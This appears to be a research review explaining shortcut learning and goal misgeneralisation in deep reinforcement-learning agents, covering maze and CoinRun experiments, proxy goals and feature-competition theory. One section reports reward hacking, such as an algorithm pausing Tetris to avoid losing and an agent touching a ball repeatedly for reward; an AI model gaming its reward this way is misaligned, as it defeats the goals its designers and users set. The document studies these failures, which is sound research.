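# Shortcut learning in deep reinforcement-learning agents: why agents rely on cues that do not generalise, and which training choices change it

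## What "shortcut" means, and how a deep reinforcement-learning agent is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more reward. An agent can collect nearly all the available reward and still have learned something its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

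During training, going to the corner earned the same reward as going to the cheese. The corner was a cue, which is any observable feature an agent can use to choose its actions, whether or not it is relevant to the goal. Shortcut learning happens when an agent learns to rely on a cue that predicts reward in training but not elsewhere. This can happen even when training appears to go well.

### How the agent learns

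The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) are simple enough to illustrate each part of the training setup. At each step the agent receives an observation, a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and picks one of four actions (up, down, left or right). Reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt. Any move that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of −0.1, and an unsuccessful episode stops after 200 steps. Each episode takes place in a new maze. A level is one particular maze layout with its objects in place, and a program that generates random levels lets experimenters test an agent on mazes it has never seen.

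Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. In these mazes, an agent that reaches the cross in five moves has a return of 0.6, one that needs nine moves has 0.2, and one that never gets there has −20. Most algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A shorter path to the same reward therefore gives a higher return even when moves carry no penalty.

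The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes and remembers. Memory matters when the observation leaves something out. As Murphy points out, a picture of a door may fit many places, each requiring a different move. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with many layers, which uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn the observation into a probability for each action. The value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy.

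Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm in this field, trains an actor, which holds the policy, together with a critic, which estimates value. PPO adjusts the weights so that the actor chooses an action more often in similar situations if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less often if it turned out worse.

The network's weights start out random, so the agent moves at random at first. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to find an invisible target in a small arena. They report that an agent makes no useful progress until it reaches the target by chance, after which it quickly learns to repeat the runs that succeeded. The reward does not indicate which feature of the scene made a run succeed, so if the cheese is always in the corner, a network that heads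 for the corner gets the same credit as one that heads for the cheese.

Algorithms also differ in whose experience they can use. PPO is on-policy: it learns from actions that the current policy has itself just chosen. An off-policy method can learn from actions chosen by any policy, including an older version of the agent or a human demonstrator. Q-learning is the standard example. It estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions from then on, and it moves each estimate towards

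r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. It keeps no separate policy. As Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the agent simply takes the action with the highest Q. Nothing in the target depends on who chose a, or why, so the agent can keep old steps in a store called a replay buffer and learn from them again.

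This difference matters for shortcuts because an on-policy agent produces its own training data. Once it takes the same corridor every time, it stops seeing the rest of the maze. More generally, Langosco and colleagues note that each update to the policy shifts the distribution of situations on which the agent trains. A replay buffer keeps some of the agent's earlier, less skilled exploration in the training data.

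### Two meanings of "shortcut"

In navigation research, a shortcut is a shorter path to a target, and taking one counts in the navigator's favour. In a classic experiment, the psychologist Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked that route and offered an array of new paths. The rats preferred the path that led directly towards the food. Tolman took this as evidence of a cognitive map, an internal representation of where places are relative to one another.

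Liu and Borisyuk apply this tradition to artificial agents. They start from the Dual Solutions Paradigm, a maze test that counts how often a person takes shortcuts. Psychologists take frequent shortcuts as a sign of survey knowledge, a map-like knowledge that goes beyond familiar routes and landmarks and lets a person plan new routes.

Researchers disagree about how much a shortcut proves. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of the rat experiment and its successors, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting. According to *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, rats often need several exposures to a set of paths before they switch to the best one, and people in walled mazes can be poor at judging the direction from one place to another.

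*Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* reports that mice that had learned two feeding places one after the other could travel between them along a path that had never brought them food. *Navigating space and the developing mind* objects to inferring a cognitive map from such a shortcut, because Tolman's finding, taken strictly, did not prove that one exists. A novel shortcut therefore seems to be evidence of flexible spatial knowledge, but not proof. It is weaker evidence when an artificial agent has passed through the same opening many times in training, since the agent could have learned to go that way from reward alone.

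*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut in machine learning as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but breaks down under harder test conditions. As an example, the paper repeats a story from a personal communication about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

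Readers often confuse the two meanings of "shortcut", particularly in papers about agents in mazes. In this report, a *shortcut route* is a shorter physical path to a target, and taking it is usually the better solution. A *shortcut rule* is a way of choosing actions that earns reward in training by relying on a cue that stops predicting reward in other settings. When Liu and Borisyuk report a high rate of shortcut use, they mean that their agents succeeded in taking a shortcut route, through a wall that sometimes opens.

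### Which tests a shortcut rule passes

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. They illustrate this with a network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. Some rules, such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel", fail even on these pictures, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures drawn in the same way, which is called overfitting.

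At least three of the remaining rules pass both checks: sorting the pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. No number of extra pictures of the same kind will distinguish between these rules.

A distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later, separates a shortcut from the intended rule. The later situations are then called *out-of-distribution*. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to other positions, their network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had relied on location. A network that used shape, the intended rule, would have passed this test too. People bring the expectation that shape is the intended rule to the task; it isn't contained in the training pictures. The pictures alone also don't determine which rule a network will learn. This network was fully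 connected, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital, it could make reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

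For a reinforcement-learning agent, the test on similar data is a run on new levels from the same generator. The cheese-seeking mouse could pass that test on any number of new mazes, as long as the cheese stayed in its corner. Geirhos and colleagues give a practical example from robotics, where policies trained in a simulator tend to do worse in the real world. They interpret this as narrow adaptation to details of the simulation, and add that varying the simulator's colours, sizes, textures and lighting helps a lot, which fits their interpretation. But a simulator can also model friction or weight incorrectly, and a robot that stumbles for that reason has not necessarily followed a misleading cue.

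An agent's own actions can also cause a shift. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields it could pick up for protection. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

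### Memorising, loss of skill and reward hacking

Several other failures resemble shortcut learning, and memorising is the easiest to rule out. Langosco and colleagues note that when the training levels have too little variety, agents tend to memorise simple sequences of actions that work only on those levels. Such an agent fails on a new level from the same generator, whereas an agent that has learned a shortcut rule still succeeds. A good score on new levels from that generator is therefore evidence against memorising but not against a shortcut rule.

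An agent's loss of skill shows up only when conditions shift from those in training. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot accompanied it and visited the spheres in the correct order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent moved through the obstacles as well as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It did this even though it could observe its past reward, and it scored lower than it would have by doing nothing.

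Here the agent behaved as if its goal were to follow its partner, which is an example of a proxy goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behaviour is similar to that of the true goal in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. Goal misgeneralisation is the failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing the proxy goal.

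The "as if" matters. The definition that Shah and colleagues give does not require the network to contain a representation of a goal, or any desire to pursue one. It does require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little further tuning would get it to perform well. Langosco and colleagues try to make "as if" measurable. For the path τ that an agent follows, they compute two probabilities:

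- p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over the candidate reward functions;
- p_dev(τ), its probability if it came from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing, averaged over the candidate policies.

An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average the larger of the two. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and then had to start from somewhere else. The authors concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For the mouse and their other video-game agents, they instead proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour.

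Shortcut rules and goal misgeneralisation overlap but are not the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the difference as one of emphasis, where goal misgeneralisation concerns shortcut reward functions and shortcut learning concerns shortcut policies. The mouse is an example of both. But an agent that chose its turns by wall colour, and just moved aimlessly once the walls were repainted, would have followed a shortcut rule without appearing to pursue any goal.

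Reward hacking happens when the reward is given for the wrong thing. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects similar stories from researchers whose evolved programs or simulated creatures often maximised well-meant measures of success in ways nobody had foreseen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this "specification gaming" and attributes it to a flawed specification, whereas goal misgeneralisation can arise from a specification that is consistent with several goals.

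Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from misgeneralisation by the agent's score on its reward, which is high when the agent hacks the reward and low when it misgeneralises.

Geirhos and colleagues also count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut. Their example is an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play. This is not a shortcut under the narrower definition, because no cue had stopped being predictive. The program trained no neural network. It searched for button presses that raised certain numbers in the game's memory, which it had chosen from a recording of a person playing, and pausing just before defeat exploited a flaw in that measure of progress. The reward in the cheese mazes had no such flaw, since the mouse received it for reaching the cheese and did not receive it when it ran to the corner instead.

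## The view that training never separated the cue from the goal

One explanation of why the mouse runs to an empty corner is that the training mazes rewarded heading to the corner as much as heading to the cheese. If that is the only cause, the remedy is to include training levels where an agent that follows the cue gets less reward than one that pursues the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these distinguishing levels.

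Researchers did not start there. Their first worry about agents that failed in new places was that the agents had practised in too few.

### Many levels, all alike in one respect

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. The experimenters trained each agent on a fixed set of levels, then tested it on new ones from the same generator. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those but only 67% of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the better of two network designs solved 98% of both. In random mazes, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

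A year later Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in older Atari benchmarks. These agents became competent on the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, they proved to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

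Enough variety in the layouts stopped these agents from memorising levels. This doesn't show that variety in general makes learning robust, because the CoinRun generator varied the platforms, gaps and monsters but always put the coin at the far right, in both training and test levels. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels trained on about two million of them without seeing the coin anywhere else. A score of 98% on new levels is therefore consistent with learning either to run to the right or to collect coins.

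### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities. They trained a CoinRun agent for 200 million steps of PPO on 100,000 levels, ten times the largest number that Procgen agents had needed. In training, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, it lay in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin.

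Nothing in training depended on whether the designers meant the goal to be the coin or the spot beside the end wall. If they had given the 10 points for reaching that spot and kept the coin as decoration, every training episode would have brought the same rewards at the same steps, and a run with the same random numbers would have produced exactly the same network. This would still be true with another million levels of the same kind.

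Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in varying shares of the levels. They counted dying or getting stuck separately from reaching the end of the level without the coin. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. An agent that missed every coin in those 2% of levels and collected all the others would have lost an average of only 0.2 points out of 10. Such a large effect from so weak a penalty is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the view that training never separated the cue from the goal. The 2% figure should not be taken as the share needed in general, since Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later needed around 10% in a maze with cheese in the corner.

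An agent that runs to the end of the level will collect some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it ignored it completely. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so saying that it ignores the coin completely would be slightly too strong.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds (independent training runs), a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They ran the check directly by making the coin invisible in the test levels. Their agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had collected coins only by accident. The two results differ slightly, but both may be right because the agents were different.

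In the replication, Shah and colleagues corrected the shortcut by placing coins at random within the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents trained this way went on to collect coins anywhere, including in the 80% of the level where training had never put one. Moving the coin a short way in nearly all levels worked, as had Langosco and colleagues' method of moving it a long way in a few.

### A wider region for the cheese

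The same idea helped the mouse much less. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a square region in the upper right corner of the maze, and widened the region from size 1 to size 16. As it grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese was placed fully at random. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the experimenters, because by then going to the corner itself often brought no reward.

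Geometry probably explains why a short spread would be enough for the coin but not for the cheese. A CoinRun character that travels from left to right comes close to the coin wherever it lies and only has to reach for it. In a maze, cheese in a far branch requires a different route from an early fork onwards. An agent with the rule "go to the upper right region, then look for the cheese" would collect nearly all the cheese in training, wherever it was placed within that region. Widening the region therefore separated the cheese from the corner square but not from the area around it.

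A study of one of these agents fits that reading. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, mainly studied the agent trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares. They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes where the cheese was outside that block and the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It did so more often when the cheese was near the fork, and the straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps along the corridors. The agent's choice therefore seems to have depended on how close the cheese appeared in the picture, and not only on how far the mouse had to walk. A simple statistical model using three such distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes,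 compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through it marked the position of the cheese. (A channel here is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze.) When they replaced the activity of those 11 channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

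This agent therefore had information about the cheese and acted on it. The description "goes to the corner and ignores the cheese" fits the agent trained with the cheese in one fixed square, but it is too simple for this one. A network can contain both something like the intended rule and a shortcut rule, and the layout of the maze can determine which one controls the next move. This is roughly what one would expect from the agent's training, which rewarded looking for the cheese near the corner but never rewarded leaving the route to the corner.

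### Keys, chests and a reliable partner

In CoinRun and the first cheese maze, the proxy matched the goal perfectly during training. The match was looser in Keys and Chests, another maze game from Langosco and colleagues. An agent that reaches a chest while holding a key opens the chest, uses up the key and earns a reward, but keys earn nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and there the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them could open nothing. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the top right corner of the screen, where the keys it already held were displayed.

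The argument from the thought experiment does not quite apply to this game. An agent that only gathered keys would have scored zero in training, so the reward did distinguish keys from chests. But training included no maze in which fetching one more key wasted time. Shah and colleagues note the same about their shield-collecting agent. Its training contained the information that apples earned reward and shields did not, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well in short episodes. A workable version of the view therefore requires only that following the cue loses little reward in the training levels, even if the cue and the goal sometimes diverge.

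The agent that followed its partner between coloured spheres is a more telling case because nobody designed it to fail. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) wanted to build an agent that could learn from others on the spot. The first sphere the agent visits always earns +1. After that, the right next sphere earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. An order is correct in either direction, so the chance of picking a correct order at random is 2/(n − 1)! for n spheres, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The agent can avoid guessing by following the expert bot.

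By the standards of the CoinRun work, this training was excellent. Whenever the agent did well, a program made the worlds larger, bumpier and more cluttered, and varied the bot's speed and how often it vanished from view. Throughout training, the bot went to the right spheres whenever it was present. Following the bot stopped leading the agent to the spheres in the right order only later, when Shah and colleagues introduced their anti-expert.

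The team's own measurements suggest that the extra variety even kept the agent dependent on the bot. They scored reliance on the expert as

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E,

where E is the expert's score and the three A's are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. An agent that makes no use of the expert gets about 0. One that merely follows gets about 0.75, and one that follows, remembers the order and carries on alone gets about 1. In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent's CT rose to 0.75, then approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while its score kept climbing. It had learned to work out the order by trial and error. When the worlds grew as the agent improved, that last phase never came, and CT stayed above 0.7.

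The team considered this a success, but it is a drawback for an agent that may one day meet a bad guide, and it came with more variety in training, not less. Shah and colleagues relay the team's suggested fix, which is to train with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns to be selective about whom it follows. The view recommends exactly this, but it works only if someone thinks of bad partners beforehand, and Shah and colleagues concede that anticipating every relevant kind of diversity is the core difficulty. Many things stay fixed throughout any training run, and nobody thinks of varying most of them.

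Agents occasionally get the missing experience without anyone planning it. Shah and colleagues also put an agent in a small world with up to ten trees, where it learned continuously, without resets. It earned +1 for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest and then earned almost no reward for a long period. It then learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and both the forest and its reward recovered. The agent's experience had changed, but the reward and the learning algorithm had not. In other runs, where an empty forest could not regrow, the agent still cut down all the trees and could not recover.

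### Why ambiguity does not settle which rule an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, and there must be a proxy goal for it to learn. They add that these conditions are not sufficient. Equal rewards explain how the mouse could learn to seek the corner, but not why it didn't learn to seek the cheese.

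A toy example from Shah and colleagues, which uses no neural network, shows how training data can fail to separate a cue from the goal. An assistant learns a traveller's taste in flights from two past bookings. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it accepts any weights that rank the flights she booked highest. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three. But both flights she chose were non-stop night flights, and the weights (1, −5, 2), which favour expensive night flights, reproduce her choices just as well. For one booking, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a daytime flight costing 8 with one stop. The two flights score −10 and −13 under the true weights, and 9 and 3 under the wrong ones, so the flight she took ranks higher under both. The two bookings rule out some weights but leave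 a large region of others, and which of these the assistant learns depends on how it searches.

For a deep network, the counterpart of "how it searches" is its inductive bias, the tendency of a network design and training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues' account shows that training can yield either the intended goal or a misgeneralised one, but they say it does not predict which.

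In CoinRun, a single training run produced two different rules, which is direct evidence that the training data did not settle which rule would be learned. Langosco and colleagues compared the actor, which chooses the moves, with the critic, which estimates the reward to come. Both had learned from the same episodes and shared the same image-processing layers. Over 950 pictures from different stages of a level, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This matched the actor's habit of running to the end, but the two differed when the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, whereas the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got there. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the actor had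 learned to move right. A plausible reason is that forecasting reward requires some sign that the reward is near, while a good move in CoinRun is nearly always a move to the right.

Langosco and colleagues report that in each of their experiments, agents trained from different random seeds behaved consistently. A defender of the view could answer that chance determines what an agent learns when the training data don't separate the cue from the goal, but chance alone would make agents from different seeds disagree. In another of their mazes, an agent trained on yellow lines usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, though nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

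Newer and broader evidence supports the same view. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents, each on one goal object or on two in succession, and then tested them in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. The training reward had not constrained most of these choices. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s for each agent, such that the chance of the agent preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents had something close to a ranking of objects, including objects they had never encountered in training.

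Part of this ranking came from the agents' earlier training. After a second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. The view could accommodate this by counting the first stage as part of the data, but when the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could noticeably change an agent's final preferences. However, Brown and Young used only one random seed for each training sequence, and order had a small effect compared with the other factors. A model that ignored order and combined an agent's training goals using fixed strengths for the visual features predicted the preferences nearly as well as one that included order.

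## The view that networks learn some features more readily than others

Seeking the corner earned the mouse as much reward in training as seeking the cheese, so something other than the reward must have favoured the corner. The obvious candidate is the network, which may learn whichever rule its design and training algorithm reach soonest and only partly learn others that earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on inductive bias. They expected agents to tend to learn proxy goals that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that can be achieved more often along the way, such as collecting keys rather than opening chests.

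The view that networks learn some features more readily than others can explain any result if it is stated loosely, because whatever an agent learned can be called easier afterwards. The view needs a measure of ease that doesn't depend on the outcome it is supposed to explain, and we also need to be able to use it to predict agents' behaviour from their training. Work on image classifiers has made good progress on the measure, and a 2026 study of maze agents has begun to make such predictions.

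### Ease of learning against predictive value

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature (roughly, a cue). *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in training, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

To vary the two independently, they made artificial data. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had two hidden numbers. The sign of the core feature, z_c, gave the right class 90% of the time. The sign of the shortcut feature, z_s, was right at most that often. The network saw only a list of 100 values,

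x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the two α's set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Since the experimenters had built the data, they could calculate how much an ideal statistical classifier would rely on each feature. They counted only a network's excess reliance on z_s as shortcut bias.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they also relied too much on the shortcut when it was the worse predictor, for example when it was 64 times as strong in the input as the other feature but right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. Linear networks showed little bias, but one hidden layer of ordinary nonlinear units was enough to create it.

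Larger features in an image can be more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a coloured circle and a coloured square in each image, and a standard image network over-relied on the circle when it was larger, even if the square's colour was the better guide to the class. In photographs of water birds and land birds, the network also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Explaining this by the background's greater availability risks circularity, because the excess reliance is itself the evidence for that availability. The experimenters therefore shrank the background or removed its colour, and the network got better at recognising birds against mismatched backgrounds.

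The cheese fills one small square of the picture, which may partly explain why the mouse learned to head for the corner instead. However, Langosco and colleagues did not measure how available either cue was.

### How a feature learned early starves another

Availability explains which feature a network learns first, but not yet why the network doesn't go on to learn the other feature, which is still present in every example.

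A simplified critic for the mouse's mazes estimates the reward as V = a + b, where *a* is the value it attaches to being at the corner and *b* the value it attaches to being at the cheese. Both start at 0, and the true reward is 1. The corner is easier to learn, so after each success *a* rises by 0.4 times the error, 1 − V, while *b* rises by 0.1 times the error.

| Successes so far | Error just before | a (corner) | b (cheese) |
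|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| many | almost 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the cheese had been the only feature, *b* would have risen to 1. It stops at 0.2 because the corner removes most of the error used to update both numbers. When the cheese moves, the corner counts four times as much as the cheese.

The same arithmetic suggests why a few counterexamples can have a large effect. If the trained agent reaches cheese away from the corner, the critic predicts 0.2, so the error is 0.8 and *b* rises by 0.08. Another thousand ordinary mazes would add almost nothing to *b*. This fits the large effect that Langosco and colleagues found when they moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels. But an agent learns from a counterexample only if it reaches the cheese, and one that heads straight for the corner may rarely do so. A classifier doesn't have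 this problem, because it receives the right answer with every example.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and named this effect *gradient starvation*. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked out the theory for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. Under cross-entropy, an example's influence on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to the right answer. Once an easy feature has pushed p close to 1, the network learns little more from that example.

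They define starvation by asking what happens at the end of training if one feature becomes stronger in the data. Let s_i be the strength of feature i, and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

so that strengthening i weakens the response to j. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their weights.

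They also showed that a small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In a two-dimensional task where no straight line could separate the classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points just enough for the horizontal coordinate alone to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common regularisers did not make it use both.

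Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that no feature can make the network completely confident. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary one on coloured images with no digit in them. But it had also learned the digits, which now outweighed the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, which a designer could not do without knowing how the data would change after training.

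More recent theory suggests that limiting confidence is only a partial cure. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks and data that fall into clusters, most of them sharing the shortcut feature. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight that a fully trained network gives to cluster k has the size

π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²),

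where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average spread within clusters. With m_k and σ² both equal to 1, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If the spread is almost zero, both get a weight close to 1. So the shortcut can keep its advantage after training has converged, and Lim and colleagues show that this can still happen under spectral decoupling. The result also qualifies Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, since their proof assumes that examples vary little within each class.

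### Competition between cues in people and animals

Psychologists described two forms of this competition long before deep learning. *Overshadowing* occurs when a learner meets two cues together and learning about one reduces learning about the other, as in the table above. *Blocking* occurs when a learner has already mastered one cue and so learns little about a second cue added later. In the critic example, if *a* had reached 1 before the cheese was present, the error would have been 0 and *b* would have stayed at 0. The update rule in that example is essentially the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning.

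One school of thought holds that part of spatial learning escapes competition between cues. On this account, people and animals build a cognitive map by exploring, without an error signal, so learning about one cue should not block adding another to the map. *The effects of spatial stability and cue type on spatial learning* (Buckley, Austen and colleagues, 2021) reviews an influential 2008 experiment by Doeller and Burgess that seemed to support this for boundaries. People learned where objects lay in a virtual arena. Learning a place relative to the wall blocked later learning about a landmark, but learning it relative to the landmark did not block later learning about the wall.

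Buckley and colleagues noticed that the landmark in that experiment had moved between trials while the wall stayed put, so walls might have seemed special only because they were stable. They had people search for invisible Wi-Fi and mobile signals in a virtual space with a C-shaped wall and a wind turbine. During the first stage, the turbine moved for half the participants and the wall moved for the other half. In the second stage, both cues stayed still, and people could use either one to find either signal. Blocking occurred whichever type of cue came first and whichever had been stable. Zhou and Mou had already found in 2019 that a landmark close to the wall could overshadow it.

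These results support the idea that error-driven learning makes cues compete, even in navigation. They don't show which cues a network will learn easily, and a wall that guides a person may be hard for a network to use.

### What the maze agents came to prefer

Brown and Young looked for cue competition in reinforcement learning. They used 8-by-8 grid mazes, each with one goal object in a random place. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which made 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps of PPO, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, which together with the original 12 made 108 in the main analysis. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, in at least some of the mazes,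 for a total of 298 agents.

For the tests, they added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The scores described in the previous section correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, averaged over all the agents and ignoring near-ties. But those scores came from each agent's own behaviour in other tests, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted its preferences without testing it.

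Among agents trained in a single stage, shape influenced choices more than colour on average. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. Not every agent followed this pattern. The agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

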